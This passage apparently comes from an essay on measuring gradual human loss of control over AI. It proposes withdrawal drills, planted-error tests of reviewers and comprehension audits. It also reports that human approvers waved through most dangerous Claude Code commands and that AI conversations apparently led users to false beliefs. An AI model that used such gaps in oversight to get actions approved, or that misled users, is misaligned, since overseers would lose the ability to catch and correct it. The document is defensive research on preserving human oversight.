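In the same model, restrictions provide only temporary safety. Suppose that helping slows each generation of AI by 5%, that there are 50 AI generations in one human generation, and that people lift their restrictions and repair all systems alike. The ratio of fully helpful systems to selfish ones then falls to about 8% of its former value within one human generation.

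Mutual dependence can also leave most people out. According to *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, if several identical groups can supply what AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than its disagreement point, which is what it would have without a deal. This happens however much AI needs the supply. A group that controlled all the advanced chips would have a strong bargaining position, but it wouldn't have to share the benefits with anyone.

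Mutual dependence, then, is worth keeping mostly as insurance. Chakraborty's proposal also leaves people in charge of goals, exceptions and the decision to intervene. If those powers worked in practice, people would be directing the AI they depend on, which would put them in a stronger position than mutual dependence alone.

### Good owners

In the February 2026 Gresham College lecture *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, Jones (2026) asks whether people might drift into a life like a pet dog's, with excellent food and free healthcare but almost nothing to decide. AI would order their groceries, catch illnesses early and arrange their company. Jones compares this life with those of cats, which live with people but can refuse and leave, and fish in a tank, which are healthy only as long as whoever runs the tank is kind and competent. Jones would rather have technology that leaves people more to do and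 decide, even if they do it less efficiently.

*Friendly AI will still be our master* makes the philosophical case against the dog's life. It uses Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, in which a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their choices without regard to their interests, even if that power is never used. A kind owner still has that power, so making AI benevolent wouldn't make people free. In *Pets, Power and Legitimacy*, Healey and Pepper ask a similar question about real pets, focusing on whether people's power over their animals is legitimate rather than whether animals should be property.

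People don't have to be better than an expert at the expert's job to keep some control. Patients can't do surgery, but they can refuse an operation, get a second opinion or sue. This is a reply to the objection that a dog loses nothing by having no vote on the household budget, since it couldn't use one. According to that objection, if AI became far more capable than people, they might be no better at running the economy than a dog is at running a house. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* admits that Pettit's theory wasn't designed for this situation and that it is unclear what contesting such an agent's decisions would involve.

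We should therefore judge welfare and control separately. A patient who refuses a good treatment keeps control but may lose their health. If a population's income doubles while its votes stop mattering, it has gained welfare and lost control, yet a single score for "human flourishing" could still rise. Losing control can also reduce welfare later, because people who can't correct a system depend on it continuing to treat them well. Many people also value having a say for its own sake, and higher incomes don't make up for losing it.

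Jones's cat shows why a test of control can't rely only on the freedom to leave. The cat can walk out through the flap whenever it likes, so such a test would rank it close to its owner. But it can't change how the household is run, and in much of Europe a house cat that left for good would struggle to survive away from people.

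## Measurements that would show humans losing practical control

People can act against a gradual loss of influence only if they notice it, so Kulveit and colleagues list things researchers could measure in the economy, culture and politics. Most of these measurements would show how much people use AI, not who directs it.

| Proposed measure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| AI's share of economic output | Use |
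| Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI | Use, unless we also know whether people could reverse them |
| AI spending that nobody supervises | Some of both |
| Share of popular content made by people | Use |
| How common and how deep relationships with AI are | Use and attachment |
| AI's skill at persuading people or moving them emotionally | What AI could do, not what it does |
| Complexity of new laws | Very roughly, whether people can still understand the rules |
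| AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces | Use |
| Whether voting and other democratic methods still change outcomes | Control |

Only the voting row measures control directly, and it is probably the hardest to fill in. Governments broke promises to voters long before AI, so researchers would need to know how often votes changed policy then. Kulveit and colleagues accept that many of these systems have no outside reference point for comparison.

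Six other indicators come closer to control, because they bear on whether people could get a different result if they wanted one.

### Switching off the AI and timing the recovery

In a withdrawal drill, an organisation switches off its AI and times how long staff take to restore essential work to an acceptable level. The drill has to cover every supplier's models, and the measured time should include how long people take to notice that something is wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides an intervention into detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting. A drill that starts with a manager's announcement leaves out detection and most of the decision-making.

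Britain already has something similar for banks and other financial firms, though not specifically for AI. The FCA, the financial regulator, gave firms until 31 March 2025 to ensure they could keep important services running within their "impact tolerances", the limits they set on acceptable disruption. A drill would be much more informative if it compared recovery time with such a limit. Suppose a payments firm could survive ten days of disruption, and its recovery takes two days in the first year's drill, four in the second and eight in the third. The firm passes all three drills, but if its recovery time keeps doubling, it will need 16 days in the fourth year. A recovery time that is rising towards the limit is a sign that control is being lost, even before it exceeds the limit.

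The best natural experiment is an old one, from spring 2023, when Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, which found that losing ChatGPT had no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of their work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes what seems to be the same study, of 36,000 users. Experienced programmers became slightly slower at simple tasks such as debugging, while less experienced ones produced more and better work without ChatGPT.

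The study is weak evidence about 2026 because it covered only a short period, some users probably got round the block, and ChatGPT was only a few months old, so hardly anyone had reorganised their work around it. The more recent cases were also only partial withdrawals, since the Pentagon always had some model running and many of METR's programmers refused to work without AI.

A short recovery time can also be misleading. If three veterans who remember the old way of working do everything during the drill, recovery times will be short only until they retire. A firm can also recover quickly by lowering its standards.

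### Planting errors for reviewers to find

Many organisations count how often people overrule an AI system. Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 welfare benefit decisions and officials overturn 100 of them, an override rate of 1%. The AI may be very good, or the officials may hardly be reading what they approve.

To find out, someone slips 100 known errors into the officials' work and counts how many they catch. If officials overturn only wrong decisions,

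override rate = AI's error rate × share of errors that officials catch.

Dividing the override rate by the share they catch therefore gives the AI's error rate.

| Planted errors caught | AI's error rate | Wrong decisions in 10,000 | Overturned | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 | 1.05% | 105 | 100 | 5 |
| 20 of 100 | 5% | 500 | 100 | 400 |

If officials catch only 20, they are letting most errors through, and the AI makes about five times as many errors as the override rate suggested. Even if the true catch rate were 29%, near the top of the plausible range for a sample of this size, about 245 errors would still get through.

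The result doesn't show why officials missed the errors. The tester could tell them that some decisions are wrong and give them more time. If they then catch 90, they had not been paying attention. If they still catch only 20, they can't judge the work, and telling them to be more careful won't help. The tester should also plant some correct decisions that look odd, because an official who rejects everything will catch every error. Somebody has to remove the planted errors before they affect anyone.

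Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, used to ask most users for permission before it ran a command, and they approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this oversight. An outside firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the tool and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

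Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in how they came out. The testers also worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Real users might do better, but they would have to do far better for their approval to be a serious safeguard.

The automated check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. A test of a human reviewer who backs up an automated check should therefore include planted errors of the kind the check misses.

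People were less passive when Claude presented a plan for approval, and rejected 39% of plans. Their rejections changed what happened, though this doesn't prove that they spotted the bad plans. They may therefore keep more control by reviewing a few plans than by approving hundreds of commands. An observer could check this by planting errors in plans too.

Applying the simple formula to Claude Code, by dividing its 3% rejection rate by 13.6%, would imply that an absurd 22% or so of all commands were dangerous. Users evidently reject commands for other reasons too, such as changing their minds, so a tester has to count only the rejections that corrected an error.

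Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests in *Human review* that organisations run "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information to make sure human review is meaningful. The ICO's draft guidance requires human involvement to be active rather than tokenistic, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

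A falling catch rate signals a loss of control. A falling override rate doesn't, unless someone has also measured the catch rate.

### Who decides when a system ends

To measure selection control, an observer would list the decisions to train, release, keep or retire AI systems. For each, the observer would record who proposed it, who could have refused it and whether anyone went against the AI's advice.

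*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes something close to this as one of 14 measures. Each time an AI company made a high-stakes decision, such as starting a training run or releasing a model, it would survey its staff about how AI was involved and how closely people oversaw it. Someone still has to design the survey and settle which decisions count as high-stakes. The paper also suggests listing the actions that AI systems may take without human approval.

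The best evidence comes from individual cases. People at OpenAI retired GPT-4o and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, which shows that they could still refuse a model. The finding that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development is less helpful. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that "leads" means Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. The person could supervise and approve the work without understanding it.

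It would be a bad sign if people approved every successor that AI recommended, or if AI systems gained the power to extend their own permissions. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, treat that power as one of three that people should not hand over. The others are the authority to make irreversible decisions and direct control of critical resources such as computing clusters.

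A long list of retired models is weaker evidence of human control than it looks, because a company that drops each model as soon as it has a better one is only doing what it already wanted to do. Decisions to end a popular or profitable system are stronger evidence, but they show only that some people are in control, and those people may be a handful of executives.

### Work that nobody can explain

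People can't sensibly change a rule or a program that none of them understands. One indicator of lost control is therefore the share of important code, rules and decisions that none of the people responsible for them could explain without AI's help.

Bodkin and colleagues have worked out how to measure this at AI companies. An outside auditor chooses a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model learns, and studies it without telling the people responsible. The auditor then calls them to a meeting at short notice, where they spend perhaps 90 minutes explaining what the work does, why they did it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find things on screen but not to answer questions. For every important aspect, at least one of them has to know the answer. If they fail, the company must stop releasing anything that depends on the work until they have filled the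 gap in their understanding.

If auditors choose at random and a quarter of all work would fail an audit, the chance that every one of n audits passes is 0.75ⁿ. Seventeen audits are enough for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% of work would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Estimating the share is harder. Four failures in 17 audits would fit a true share from about 7% to 50%, so a company would need many more audits to tell whether the problem was growing.

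Nobody has piloted these audits yet, but Bodkin and colleagues studied how people review code in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. On changes with signs of AI use, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines by June 2026 as in early 2024. On other changes, they were writing 46% as many. Yet the share of those other changes that were formally reviewed stayed at about 80%, so counting reviews would have missed the decline in comments.

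The rate may have declined because reviewers were spreading the same amount of attention over far more code. The typical regular contributor was submitting 183% more code, or nearly three times as much. If reviewers had written the same total number of comments as before, that increase alone would have cut the rate to about 35% of its old level.

Comments are only a rough sign of understanding, since a reviewer can understand good code and have nothing to say. Bodkin and colleagues quote more direct testimony from Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". But he is one person, and even before AI, companies had plenty of code that nobody understood, usually because its author had left. Auditors should include some work from before 2024 for comparison.

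Passing an audit would also leave a lot untested. Bodkin and colleagues don't ask staff to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do that reliably. Their audits cover AI research, not public rules, but an auditor could use the same method on officials who approved an AI-drafted benefit rule by asking them who would lose money under it.

### How much states and firms still need people

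According to the gradual disempowerment argument, people have influence partly because governments and employers need them. The ideal measure would be what a state or firm would lose if people stopped working, paying taxes or obeying.

Kulveit and colleagues use two American figures, labour's share of economic output and consumer spending, which are rough measures of human influence. Both were stable in data published by 2024, which is too early to show much effect from AI agents. A lasting fall in either would be worrying, but both could stay high while people lost influence.

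Labour's share of income measures how much employers pay workers, not whether they could manage without them. Two firms may each spend 60% of their income on wages, even though one could replace its staff with AI next month and the other couldn't. Consumer spending, meanwhile, would hardly change if governments replaced lost wages with monthly payments, even if nobody needed the recipients' work.

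Strikes would be more informative because they are withdrawal tests in which people stop working. If a week's strike used to stop 80% of a company's output and a similar one now stops 20%, its workers have lost most of their leverage, whatever has happened to their pay. For taxes, researchers could track the share of government revenue that comes from people's wages and purchases. For consent, they could count how many people would have to refuse an order to make it fail. If a police operation once needed 500 officers and now needs 20 operators, far fewer people can stop it by refusing.

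AI companies could be an early example of the trend. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how many researchers they employ and what share of their research spending goes to computing rather than people. That share could rise just because chips became more expensive, so the two figures are best read together.

### Would people still want it if they knew the cost?

People may want to keep an AI system because it serves them well, or because they don't know how it has harmed them. Learning about the harm should make people in the second group somewhat less keen to keep it.

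Nobody seems to have run this experiment. *Who's in Charge?* provides the closest evidence. It found that users gave higher ratings to conversations that had apparently led them to false beliefs. It also found that conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common over time in the feedback data, though the researchers don't know why. Some users treated Claude as an authority figure, and some seemed to follow its scripts for personal decisions word for word. None of this shows what the users would have wanted if they had known more.

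A direct test could measure how well programmers work without AI, now and a year later. The researchers would tell a randomly chosen half how much their skills had changed, ask everyone whether they wanted to keep using AI as before, and then see what they did. If people who learned that they had lost half their skill were just as keen to continue as similar people who had not been told, that would be a warning sign that they were losing practical control.

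This result would not be conclusive, because a programmer who works five times as fast with AI might sensibly accept the loss. It would be more telling if people responded in the same way to losing 5% and losing 50%. The result also depends on who writes the information, since a supplier could make the loss hard to find in a leaflet and a campaigner could exaggerate it.

### Four recent proposals

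Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, define a dependency ratio as the AI's performance alone divided by the performance of the person and AI together. If the AI scores 80 alone and the pair scores 90, the ratio is 0.89, which they would class as AI-dominated.

The formula leaves out the person's own score. Someone who scores 85 unaided would lose 5 points by giving up the AI, and someone who scores 10 would lose 80, but both have a ratio of 0.89. The ratio reflects how little the person adds, which is 10 points in both cases. It is therefore a better guide to how easily an employer could replace the person than to how much the person depends on AI.

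Di Santi and Florida's drift rate, the yearly change in a person's score on repeated tests without AI, is more useful. For example, a fall from 85 to 75 over two years is a drift of −5 points a year. So far they have tried their measures only on simulated people, and they describe the ratio's thresholds as heuristic.

Shu and Wei suggest counting how many software releases, repairs and permission changes AI tools start, and how often people override them. The first count measures how much AI is used, and the second has the same ambiguity as the 1% override rate. They are aware of this and warn about people who merely ratify a machine's decisions under time pressure, but they offer no data. Their main theorem, that people stay in charge if AI lacks the three powers they list, nearly assumes its conclusion.

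*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a more abstract index. It subtracts what a person can expect to achieve after dealing with an AI adviser from what they could have achieved without one, judging both by the person's original goals. Fixing the goals is sensible because an adviser could otherwise improve its score by changing what the person wants. However, a benevolent adviser lowers the index, so a person who depended completely on one could appear to have lost nothing. The work is pure theory, and researchers would need a comparison group without the adviser to use it.

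*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* discusses whether people could reverse a delegation in practice, not just whether they have the right to. This question comes closest to practical control. The paper relies on argument alone and includes no procedure for answering it, but a withdrawal drill would provide one.

### Reading the indicators together

The strongest sign of lost control would be reviewers catching fewer planted errors while recovery takes longer. Either change alone leaves some protection. An organisation with careless reviewers can still switch the AI off when a customer or journalist finds a fault, and good reviewers can still correct individual mistakes when the organisation can't switch the AI off. When both get worse, errors go through and the organisation can't easily stop using the AI. If employers and governments also need people less, people harmed by the errors have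 less power to insist on a remedy.

High satisfaction would make this pattern more worrying, because nobody would be pressing for change. By contrast, heavy use of AI and a very low override rate are no cause for alarm if reviewers catch 95 of 100 planted errors and the organisation recovers from a drill in two days.

National averages could hide slow recovery in the industries that matter most. Suppose nine industries can recover from losing AI in one day and the payments industry needs 60. The average is about seven days, but the other nine can't pay staff or suppliers for 60 days. Results should therefore include the worst figure for each essential service.

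Averages within one organisation can mislead too. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes recruitment in which a manager carefully weighs up the successful candidates but rejects others with a click because an automated process scored them low. If errors were planted across all applications to test the manager, the overall share caught would overstate how well the manager reviews the people who are rejected.

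Separate drills can miss shared weaknesses. Five banks might each plan to move to the same second AI supplier, which has room for only one of them. Each bank would pass a drill on its own, but four would fail if all five had to move on the same day. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that safeguards that look separate may fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure.

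Small error rates can also add up. Shu and Wei give the chance of at least one irreversible loss in N independent actions as 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the chance of such a loss per action. If p is one in a million, an organisation whose AI takes a million actions has a 63% chance of at least one irreversible loss, even though its average error rate would look excellent.

Once regulators turn any of these figures into targets, organisations will be tempted to improve the figure without improving human control. Reviewers with a quota of overrides can overturn good decisions to meet it. Managers can schedule drills for a quiet week, plant obvious errors, or add a human signature to a choice that AI has already made. A government could protect labour's share of output by paying people to do work that nobody needs.

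Bodkin and colleagues propose precautions that would help against some of this. They want outsiders to choose what to test, give little notice and pick part of the sample at random. They also want audits to be free of blame, so that staff have less reason to cheat. The auditors have their own conflict of interest, though, because they may rely on the companies for money or access. It would be safer if the companies couldn't choose their auditors.

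### Which signs come early

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may cede authority before anyone detects the small losses of control that led to it. It suggests following the same systems over time, which requires indicators that change early.

Planting errors is probably the quickest test. Anthropic could see vigilance fall within a single session, and an organisation could repeat the test every month. Comprehension audits could show a decline within a few quarters if there were enough of them. Yearly drills are slower, but they are the only direct measure of how hard it would be to stop using the AI, and a rising recovery time can give several years' warning.

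National wage and tax figures will probably fall late, when employers and governments may already be able to do without many people. Formal decisions about shutting down AI systems are also a late sign, since people can keep the right to decide long after they lose the ability to use it.

Kulveit and colleagues list the location of the critical thresholds as an open question, but an organisation can still set its own. The payments firm that could survive ten days of disruption might decide to act once recovery takes more than five. The eight-day recovery in the third year's drill would then prompt the firm to act while it could still leave.

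An organisation would have to act on the alarm, for instance by having some teams regularly work without AI. It would also need early drills to compare later ones with. If it waits until 2030 to run its first drill and recovers slowly, it won't know whether its staff have lost the ability to work without AI or were never any faster.
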